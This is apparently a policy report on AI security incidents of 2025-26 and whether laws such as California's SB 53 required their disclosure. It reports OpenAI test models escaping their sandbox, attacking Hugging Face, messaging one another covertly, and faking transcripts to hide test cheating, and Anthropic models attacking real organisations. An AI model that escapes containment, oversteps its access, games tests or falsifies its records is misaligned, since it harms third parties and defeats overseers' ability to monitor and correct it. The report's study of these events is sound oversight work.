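Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these cases, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model it had never released. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models that their developers never release publicly.

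The answer also matters for weight theft. A developer's most capable model is often unreleased, and thieves may want that one most. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development before release. But if the Act's research exemption applies, a developer whose best model was stolen a month before launch could argue that Article 55 did not require a report.

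## Leaks and intrusions at AI companies in 2025 and 2026

At least nine security failures at AI developers and their suppliers became public in 2025 and 2026, not counting insider theft and break-ins by the companies' own models. No theft of a frontier model's weights seems to have been publicly confirmed. But outsiders obtained chat logs, source code and login credentials, and one group spent about two weeks using a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release.

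### Files left in the open

Three of the nine incidents did not require a break-in. In January 2025 Gal Nagli, a researcher at the cloud security firm Wiz, searched the web addresses of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and found a database that anyone could open without a password. According to Wiz, it held over a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys, and a visitor could have taken full control of it. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly secured the database. Wiz published its account on 29 January, according to The Stack. Theft of model weights was of little concern, because DeepSeek gives away the weights of its main models.

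Anthropic accidentally exposed internal material twice within days in March 2026. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company left nearly 3,000 files publicly available, including a draft blog post about Mythos, a model it had not yet announced. Then, on 31 March, it released a version of its programming tool Claude Code with a debugging file that should have stayed internal. Anyone could use the file to reconstruct about 512,000 lines of source code, according to TechSpot. The security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the file and posted about it on X, and within hours other people had copied the code to several public sites (InfoQ, *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*, 2026).

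Anthropic called the Claude Code leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Nobody broke in, but a company could also lose its weights through human error, and the law may treat that differently from theft. SB 1047 would have covered an accidental release of weights, but under SB 53 a developer that published its weights by mistake could argue that it had nothing to report.

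### Attacks through suppliers and shared software

The other six incidents involved suppliers or software that many companies share. In November 2025 hackers used a fraudulent text message to get into Mixpanel, an analytics company that tracked how people used OpenAI's website for software developers. They copied names, email addresses and approximate locations. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI told the public the next day in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). OpenAI said Mixpanel had noticed the attack on 9 November, while SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) gives the date as 8 November.

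Four attacks in spring 2026 instead used free software packages that other people maintain and AI developers build into their products. An attacker who adds malicious code to a popular package can reach every company that installs the new version.

On 31 March 2026 attackers released a malicious version of Axios, a package for sending web requests. OpenAI ran it in an automated process that had access to a certificate identifying Mac apps as OpenAI's own. The company announced this on 10 April in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). OpenAI thought the attackers had probably failed to copy the certificate, but replaced it anyway. Microsoft blamed North Korean hackers, according to CPO Magazine's *Axios Supply Chain Attack Hits OpenAI*.

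Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach around the same time (Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*). The breach was linked to malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source AI tool Mercor used, which were online for about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. The hackers may have taken the social security numbers of more than 40,000 people, as well as details of how several competing AI developers choose and label their training data (The Next Web (2026)). Meta paused its work with Mercor. OpenAI continued but began investigating whether the breach had exposed its training data.

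On 11 May hackers added malware to 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of tools for building websites (SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*). At OpenAI, the malware infected two employees' devices and copied credentials from internal source code repositories. At the French AI company Mistral, it infected one developer's device and led to malicious versions of the packages that Mistral's customers install. The hackers then offered 450 of Mistral's repositories for sale.

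The Record attributes both the LiteLLM and the TanStack attacks to a criminal gang, TeamPCP, although another gang, Lapsus$, claimed the Mercor breach. In August, Australian police arrested two people whom they accuse of being leading members of TeamPCP. The police say the group compromised more than a thousand organisations, according to Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026). The European Commission was one of them, so AI developers have some reason to worry about the security of the reports they send to its AI Office.

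Security claims like ASL-3 cover attacks by criminal gangs such as TeamPCP. TeamPCP apparently did not get any model weights from OpenAI, but this is weak evidence about how well OpenAI would protect them from a gang that was looking for them, because TeamPCP was spreading malware widely and taking whatever it found.

### Using a model without holding its weights

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. It withheld the model from the public because Mythos was so good at finding software flaws, according to *Anthropic AI Model Source Code Leak and Restricted Release* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a few people in a private chat group guessed the model's web address and started using Mythos the same day.

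One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Fortune (2026), and the group based its guess partly on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor. Leaked details about how the company names and arranges things helped strangers find a restricted model within weeks, though such details may seem harmless when they leak.

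The group could send requests to Mythos and read the answers, but it did not have the model's weights. Anthropic could end the access by cancelling the group's credentials, and could review any logs it had of the requests. It could have done neither if the group had stolen a copy of the weights. SB 53's provision on weights would probably not apply here, even if the group had used Mythos to injure someone, because using a model is not the same as accessing its weights.

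A company can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. Anthropic accused Chinese firms of using large networks of accounts to do this with Claude (*Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026)). According to Communications of the ACM, OpenAI had said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have distilled its models, but did not accuse it of a breach. Distillation would have given the firms an imitation of the model without their needing to get past any of the controls on its weights, though headlines sometimes call it model theft.

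### Who told the public

| Incident | What got out | Who found it | Who told the public first, and when | Legal duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek database, January 2025 | Chats, secret keys | Wiz | Wiz, the same month | Possibly the GDPR |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | OpenAI users' names and email addresses | Mixpanel | OpenAI, 17 or 18 days after Mixpanel noticed | Possibly the GDPR |
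| Anthropic's files, March 2026 | Nearly 3,000 files, including a draft about Mythos | Outsiders | Fortune, days before the Claude Code leak | None apparent |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Source code | Chaofan Shou | Shou, the same day | None apparent |
| Mercor, March 2026 | Personal data, possibly training methods | Unclear | Unclear; Mercor had confirmed it by 2 April | State breach notification laws |
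| Axios attack on OpenAI, March 2026 | Possibly a signing certificate | OpenAI | OpenAI, 10 days later | None apparent |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Use of the running model | Unclear | Bloomberg, about two weeks later | None clear |
| TanStack attack on OpenAI, May 2026 | Credentials | OpenAI | OpenAI, two days later | None clear |
| TanStack attack on Mistral, May 2026 | Source code | Unclear | Mistral announced the malicious packages within a day; the hackers advertised the code | None clear |

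Outsiders first reported four of the nine cases (44%), and OpenAI first reported three. The Mercor and Mistral cases are harder to assign. If outsiders reported both first, their share rises to two thirds.

Companies clearly announced three of the incidents before anyone else reported them, and all three affected OpenAI, which had kept quiet about its 2023 intrusion. OpenAI may have become more open, but it also needed its users to act. Mac users had to update their apps after both software attacks, and the people whose details Mixpanel had lost needed to watch for fraudulent emails. OpenAI could hardly have told every Mac user to update by a certain date without giving a reason. The theft of a model's weights would not require customers to do anything, so a company could more easily keep it secret.

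Others made all three of Anthropic's incidents public. This reflects less badly on Anthropic than it appears to, because two of the incidents were accidental publications that outsiders could see as soon as Anthropic could.

The nine are also an unrepresentative sample. Anyone who looks can find an open database or a badly packaged file, and a gang that wants to sell stolen code has to advertise it. A spy who copied files from an internal network and told nobody would not appear in the table. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Most of these seem to concern the companies' control of their own models, as in the July attack that O'Brien (2026) described in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, but the number gives a rough idea of how many incidents could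 be missing from the table.

The law probably required few of the nine disclosures. Mercor's is the clearest case of a required disclosure, because its breach involved social security numbers. Mercor faced at least seven class actions by late April, according to the OECD monitor's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). Breach notification laws protected Mercor's workers, but gave nobody a right to hear about the AI developers' training methods. State laws generally would not have required Mixpanel's disclosure, since a name and an email address are not enough to trigger them. The GDPR might have, if the data included Europeans.

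The SEC's rule did not apply to OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral or Mercor, because none was a listed company at the time. SB 53 was in force during all seven 2026 incidents, but none is known to have involved model weights or an injury. The EU's Code of Practice might have applied to the Mythos and TanStack incidents, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral had promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. It is debatable whether these incidents were serious enough to qualify.

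### What the companies had said about their security

OpenAI suffered two software attacks, and the second involved a weakness similar to one the company had described after the first. In April, it blamed the first attack, the Axios incident, on a misconfigured automated process, which it said it had "addressed". The process had no minimum release age, a setting that blocks packages published too recently. People usually spot malicious packages quickly, so even a short wait can stop this kind of attack. The malicious Mistral packages, for example, were online for about three hours.

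OpenAI then began introducing such controls more widely but had not finished by 11 May. It admitted in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the two infected devices lacked the updated settings that would have blocked the malware. The attack also reached OpenAI's signing certificates, so Mac users had to update again, by a deadline five weeks after the previous one.

The April statement may have been true, since it concerned one automated process and the May attack came through employees' devices. Still, a reader in April could easily have thought that OpenAI had solved the problem. To its credit, OpenAI explained in May which control was missing and why, which is more than California's four-item form would have required.

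Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous for the public and that only chosen partners would have access, warning of "unprecedented cybersecurity risks" (quoted in Davies, 2026). The restriction failed on the first day. In a statement quoted in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026), Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had found no sign of any effect on its core systems. If Anthropic's account is right, the episode is strong evidence against the way it restricted access, but almost none against its ASL-3 claim about weights.

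Anthropic may have learned of the access from the press, because the group could still use Mythos when Bloomberg published its story. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the breach may have exposed other Anthropic models. The breach is probably the contractors' use of unreleased models that Anthropic described in its August Risk Report. If so, Anthropic gave its fuller account about four months after the access began.

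Mistral (2026) helped its customers by publishing an advisory that listed the malicious packages and explained how to check for them. In the advisory, Mistral reported "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure" and did not mention any stolen code. It closed the investigation on 14 May. But according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, Mistral confirmed to a security news site that the hackers had compromised a system for managing code.

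TeamPCP said it had five gigabytes of Mistral's code for training and running models, and asked for no more than $25,000. Mistral said the affected data was not part of its core repositories. TeamPCP had a reason to exaggerate the theft, and Mistral had a reason to play it down. The low price fits Mistral's account a little better, though TeamPCP may just have wanted a quick sale.

On 17 September somebody again advertised Mistral's source code on a criminal forum. Mistral denied that anyone had broken into its systems, as Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*. Amir (2026) pointed out in the TechRadar article *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that the code looked much like what had leaked in May. If the seller was offering the same files again, the code could be genuine and Mistral's denial true. Outsiders could have checked this if Mistral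 had published a list in May of the repositories the hackers had copied.

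## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and its disclosure

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. No state law clearly required OpenAI to report the attack. Outsiders still know far more about it than about the 2023 hack of OpenAI's staff forum, because Hugging Face announced it within days and OpenAI later published a long account of what went wrong.

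### Who knew and who told

The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made it public on 16 July. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement and determined that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but it did not know whose model it was.

OpenAI did not know about its connection to the attack either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's August technical report, its staff discovered the connection three days later, while investigating an alert about their own systems. They found Hugging Face login credentials among files the models had saved, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

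| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The attack peaked | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | An unidentified AI system had broken in |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence of its own role and told Hugging Face | Nothing about the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its role | The attackers were OpenAI's own models |
| 29 July | Hugging Face published a 23-page report, and OpenAI a seven-point update | Details of the attack, mostly from the victim |
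| 5 August | OpenAI staff spoke at Black Hat, a security conference | The trouble had begun in May |
| 26 August | OpenAI and a group of outside reviewers published reports | How OpenAI had handled earlier warnings, and how the models had worked together |

Once OpenAI knew, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role secret, because Hugging Face already had the name of one of OpenAI's servers. The announcement is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would handle an incident that only its own staff knew about.

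OpenAI published most of the details under pressure. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner, who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, as saying that the company should share "far more details" so that others could learn from the attack. OpenAI published a short update on 29 July and promised more "in the coming weeks" (Fortune, 2026). It published the full report four weeks later.

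### Why OpenAI did not have to tell California

California's SB 53, the only one of the three state laws in force in July 2026, requires developers to report four classes of critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that three of the four classes did not apply to the attack because they require actual harm.

| Class of incident | Did the attack qualify? |
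|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury | No. The attack injured nobody, and OpenAI has not reported any theft of weights |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No. The known damage was far smaller |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt |
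| A model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring | Possibly |

The deception class applies only if the model deceived its developer outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and tried to complete a test with stolen information. But the models might simply have used every means available without hiding what they did. Evidence published in August makes deception more plausible. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the outside reviewers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts they examined contained faked records of the models' own actions. All the fakes they found were small experiments and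 easy to spot.

According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the models were trying to hide their cheating from the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI could argue that a scorer is not part of its "controls or monitoring", but its staff would also rely on the models' transcripts to find out what a model had done, so a faked transcript could mislead them too.

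The exception for tests probably would not have helped OpenAI, because it covers tests designed to elicit deception and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* claims that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the law's wording better.

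Catastrophic risk is the hardest requirement to meet. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that the attack caused limited financial loss and no injuries, far short of the disasters the law describes. They added that better hacking abilities make a model potentially more dangerous, as do most other improvements. Someone arguing that the attack was reportable could reply that risk can rise well before anyone gets hurt, and could quote OpenAI's own description of the models' abilities as "a critical shift in the security landscape". The state's view that the attack was not reportable is defensible, but the law does not clearly settle the matter.

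The deadline makes this class harder to apply. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report would have been due by 4 August, about three weeks before the outside reviewers published their evidence of faked records. In the meantime, Cal OES could not look at the transcripts as OpenAI could. Arnold and Llerena objected that the law makes reporting depend on facts that often emerge only through a report.

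State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. SB 1047 might have, but it also required an incident to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument.

### The hearing on 10 August

Two California Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity less than three weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the committees that the public knew about the recent incidents because companies had chosen to disclose them, not because the law required it.

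Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether Cal OES had received any reports through its SB 53 portal. According to CalMatters' transcript, Snow replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, and that OpenAI's incident "did not meet the threshold". He did not say how many reports had arrived or which part of the definition the attack did not meet.

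Bauer-Kahan had earlier said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She was partly pointing out that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and she did not accuse any company of breaking it. Her doubt matters because she leads the committee that handled the bill. SB 53 allows Cal OES to share reports with the legislature, but she could not tell whether companies were sending any.

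The legislators also had an incomplete summary of the law. The background paper for the hearing, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes reportable incidents as those that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It omits deception, the only category that might have applied. Bauer-Kahan also omitted it when she listed the law's thresholds for Snow.

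Snow called the incidents the first publicly confirmed cases in which frontier models had broken into uninvolved companies' live systems on their own. Since then, he said, Cal OES had briefed developers on their duties under SB 53 and begun setting up procedures to respond to reports of extreme AI incidents. The law had been in force for more than seven months.

A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security incident at an AI company. That is a reasonable explanation for excluding a stolen laptop or a fraudulent email, but it is less convincing for an attack that the office's deputy director considered unprecedented.

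### What OpenAI's account revealed about its monitoring

OpenAI's staff had seen several warning signs before the attack, according to the company's August report:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw a model exchanging messages with other models, and saw models reach the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to models that were using an internal software service to pass messages and explore the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
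- On 5 July, after the same service had crashed, staff discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, and OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw the next day.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. Models reached the internet again a day later.

OpenAI says that on 5 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message channel or understand its significance. But the staff who investigated the alert on 27 June had already identified the channel. So the monitoring had partly worked, and the main failure was that the right people did not hear about the results or act on them. Google had a similar problem with Linwei Ding's uploads.

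The alert of 19 July reflects less well on OpenAI's monitoring. Models from OpenAI's tests had triggered it by taking separate actions against the company's own systems, and those actions had not contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found its role in the week-old break-in only because of this alert. Without it, the company might have had to wait for Hugging Face's investigators to recognise the server name and call.

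OpenAI conceded that "some early signals" could have prompted an earlier response. This admission is more useful for judging its security than any of the four items on California's form. OpenAI could have completed the form accurately by giving the date and writing that models under test had broken into another company, without mentioning the June and July alerts.

The report also gives some evidence about how OpenAI protects model weights. On 19 July, models gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's cloud systems and access to credentials for a service that stores its secrets. Someone trying to steal weights would want that kind of access. After the attack, OpenAI moved the weights of the main model involved and closely related models into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original research locations. This suggests that OpenAI had guarded the original copies less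 tightly, though it does not show that the models could have reached them.

All of this is OpenAI's own account. The company says the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings, but OpenAI had retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers. The report also left out the exact instructions OpenAI gave the models, as Forlini pointed out.

### What the outside reviewers agreed not to examine

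John Lindsay, who represented OpenAI at the August hearing, told legislators that the investigation was "not a mark your own homework exercise". This was largely true of the investigation into the models' behaviour. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment for the assessment, examined about 1,300 transcripts and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

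They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour.

The reviewers also agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise went, and how well OpenAI had investigated it and planned to fix it. These questions would have tested the company's security. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the alert of 19 July. Nearly all the data the reviewers examined was from 7 July or later, after OpenAI had dealt with the earlier alerts. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not set out to confirm its claims.

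Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Mission Local that the reviewers had done a good job but had hardly discussed "OpenAI's organizational failures". He said it was still unclear what the company had known and when.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the review, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. The reviewers said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text. The agreed scope therefore matters more than the known redactions, because the reviewers did not assess OpenAI's safeguards.

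The reviewers could not run the main model involved in the attack or directly inspect OpenAI's systems. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse it. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two involved in the attack. They caught it making mistakes, and although they noticed no lies, they could not rule them out.

According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough independent investigation would need to run all the models involved, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. The OpenAI review had only some of these. Its scope may have been narrow partly because the reviewers had originally planned to spend only two days there. They called the arrangement an excellent precedent, and no developer had to allow even a review this limited.

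### Anthropic, Meta and the incident in May

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Kyla Guru, who represented Anthropic at the August hearing, said the company had reviewed 141,000 test logs. An outside partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, but the instructions told the model it had no internet access. The model then attacked real organisations whose names closely resembled those of the fictional targets.

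Anthropic had the evidence in its logs all along, but did not look for it until OpenAI's announcement. A duty to report incidents within 15 days of discovery would have made no difference before then.

SB 53 would have been an even poorer fit for these incidents than for OpenAI's. Anthropic said its models had not broken out of their environment and had believed they were still in an exercise, so there was little sign that they had deceived the company. Guru also said one of the models was not a frontier model, which would put its actions outside the law's definition.

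Meta also disclosed an incident. Much less is known about it than about the others, but at the hearing Snow named Meta among the companies whose AI had gained unauthorized access to other businesses' live systems. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, KQED had warned that silence from Meta, Google DeepMind, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers did not mean they had had no similar incidents, and the warning proved right about Meta within three weeks.

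OpenAI's own disclosures were also incomplete. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in May, a dormant wiki that the European Commission later asked about. Mission Local describes the incident as previously undisclosed. OpenAI's August report had described other events from May, but not this one. OpenAI may have thought the takeover was unrelated to Hugging Face, or may not have known about it when it wrote the report.

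The difference between the victims may also have affected disclosure. Hugging Face had a security team, logs and the name of an OpenAI server, and OpenAI announced its role a day after discovering it. Nobody was likely to notice the intrusion into the dormant wiki and trace it to OpenAI. If companies mainly disclose incidents that someone else could expose, voluntary disclosure will miss many incidents whose victims are not paying attention.

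### The state investigations

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could act without a report under SB 53. He announced a formal investigation into the attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). By then the investigation had widened to other incidents involving OpenAI's models. The Law360 headline *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* suggests that at least one other authority had already subpoenaed the company.

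On 30 September, Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, as Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta*.

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports that Bonta attributes the attack on Hugging Face to that lack of safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and calls it a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms the public.

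The state is therefore challenging OpenAI's claims about safety because of an incident that, according to state officials, OpenAI did not have to report. These positions are consistent, because a company can have no duty to report an attack and still have misled people about the precautions that should have prevented it. Bonta could draw on accounts that Hugging Face and OpenAI had already made public. If both companies had kept quiet, he might have had no reason to open a case.

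The suit could also make other developers more cautious about what they publish. OpenAI released its report on 26 August, and the state sued less than three months later. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that under a mostly voluntary system, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than those that do not. A developer with an incident nobody else has noticed might conclude that staying silent is safer. OpenAI, though, could hardly have stayed silent about Hugging Face, and trying to conceal the incident could have left it in a position more like Uber's.

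By early December, no court seems to have ruled on the state's claims. If the case proceeds without an early settlement, California could demand internal records and question OpenAI's staff under oath about the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, which the outside reviewers did not investigate.

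## Proposals to widen the reporting duty and the objections

After the attack on Hugging Face, companies, lawyers and state officials proposed making more incidents reportable. Most of their proposals concern attacks by a developer's own models. Only one clearly covers the theft of a developer's weights when nobody is hurt, although such a theft would be the best test of a security claim like ASL-3.

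### Attacks by models and attacks on developers

On 3 August 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for mandatory disclosure of hacks by AI companies' agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, a law it supported only after Governor Newsom signed it.

OpenAI wanted the law to make developers monitor frontier models during training and testing for serious incidents, meaning conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose the third party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

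The request addresses a gap. In the AGORA text of SB 53, the legislature describes incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's "post-deployment impacts", but OpenAI had never released the main model behind the July attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode mocked other parts of OpenAI's post but welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers.

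OpenAI said the rules should require monitoring as well as reporting (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). But unless legislators also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect another attack like the one in July and still have no duty to tell the state.

OpenAI's definition is also narrow. The attack on Hugging Face would meet it, but the takeover of the dormant German wiki might not, if the wiki held nothing confidential. Because the definition requires a third party to be involved, it would leave out the events of 19 July, when models gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. Those events are better evidence about the safety of OpenAI's weights than the attack on Hugging Face. A hack of OpenAI by a person, like the one in 2023, would also fall outside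 the definition.

Newsom considered a broader change. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, he told officials to advise him on several possible amendments to the state's AI safety laws. One would add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition, including those that had recently come to light at large developers, and would probably cover the events of 19 July. Newsom did not mention stolen weights, but officials were free to add them to his list.

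### A duty to report before anyone is hurt

In their July commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Llerena argued that model theft and loss of control should be reportable "even in the absence of harm". For weight theft, this would mean dropping the harm condition.

One proposal would base the reporting duty on which information would most change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. The suggested categories are unexpected events, signs of advanced abilities in fields like biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Under that test, OpenAI might have had to report the 2023 intrusion into its staff forum, even though the hacker reportedly took no model weights.

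The test is vague, so a developer that regarded a break-in as routine could decide that it would not change anyone's understanding. Arnold and Llerena would therefore let an agency write detailed rules and revise them, adding new kinds of incident and dropping those it already understands well. They think a wide duty is reasonable as long as the reports are short, and would keep today's narrow categories for more demanding disclosures.

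They also want the authorities to have investigative powers. The advocacy group ARI had argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

Arnold and Llerena listed questions that the public could not yet answer about the July attack: how OpenAI detected the breach, how long that took, whether the company had seen similar incidents before, and whether the test environment was properly secured. Officials could check a company's security claims against such answers, which they could hardly do with the four items on California's form. OpenAI voluntarily answered several of these questions in August. An agency with investigative powers could demand answers from a less willing company, provided the agency knew that something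 had happened.

Ziosi and colleagues are less specific in the summary of *Trust but Verify*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November. They warn that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies and that waiting could leave society exposed. They write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" and that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle whether a theft that hurts nobody counts as a serious incident.

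| Proposal, 2026 | Attacks by a developer's own models | Theft of weights that hurts nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Arnold and Llerena, July | Reportable | Reportable |
| Delangue, 3 August | Companies would have to disclose them | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, 21 August | Developers would have to monitor for attacks on third parties | Not mentioned |
| Newsom's order, 18 September | Reportable, if officials endorsed the change | Not mentioned |
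| State recommendations, 18 November | Probably reportable | Unclear |

### Where the proposals stand

SB 53's definition has not changed. OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session. Three weeks after the session ended, Newsom was still seeking advice on a new definition.

In September Newsom did sign SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks*. The state must publish its criteria for the assessors by 1 May 2027. Neither the newspaper nor the governor's office describes the law as changing incident reporting, though an assessor might find an incident that a company had missed.

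On 18 November, the Governor of California announced the recommendations made under the September order. They include expanding safety incident reporting, but the announcement does not specify which incidents would become reportable. The state's Government Operations Agency consulted Cal OES, the office that receives the reports.

On 1 December Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. Newsom did not name the lawmakers, according to Wolffe (2026) in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*. He planned another executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing to carry out the recommendations. State senators Josh Becker and Jerry McNerney have announced their own AI proposals, Becker's on the pace of AI development and McNerney's on safety standards and evaluations.

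The bills' prospects depend largely on Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect. The new legislature meets on 7 December, and Becerra is more likely than Newsom to decide whether to call a special session, in which new laws could take effect immediately. In November Becerra promised to put "full incident reporting" into law. That could mean requiring companies to report every theft of model weights, or only more of the attacks by models that prompted the recommendations.

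Less has happened in Washington. The Next Web described Congress as deadlocked in August, and in November Newsom was still accusing the federal government of failing to create any meaningful AI oversight. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and has suggested early 2027 for it, when the new Congress arrives.

OpenAI's strategy, which it calls "reverse federalism," is for states to adopt compatible rules that eventually become the national standard. If the strategy works, the harm condition could end up in federal law unless the states remove it first.

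### Too many trivial reports

There are good reasons for Cal OES's position that SB 53 was never meant to cover every security incident at an AI company. Arnold and Llerena quote a finding by the evaluator METR that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If legislators defined loss of control loosely, ordinary testing could produce reportable incidents every day.

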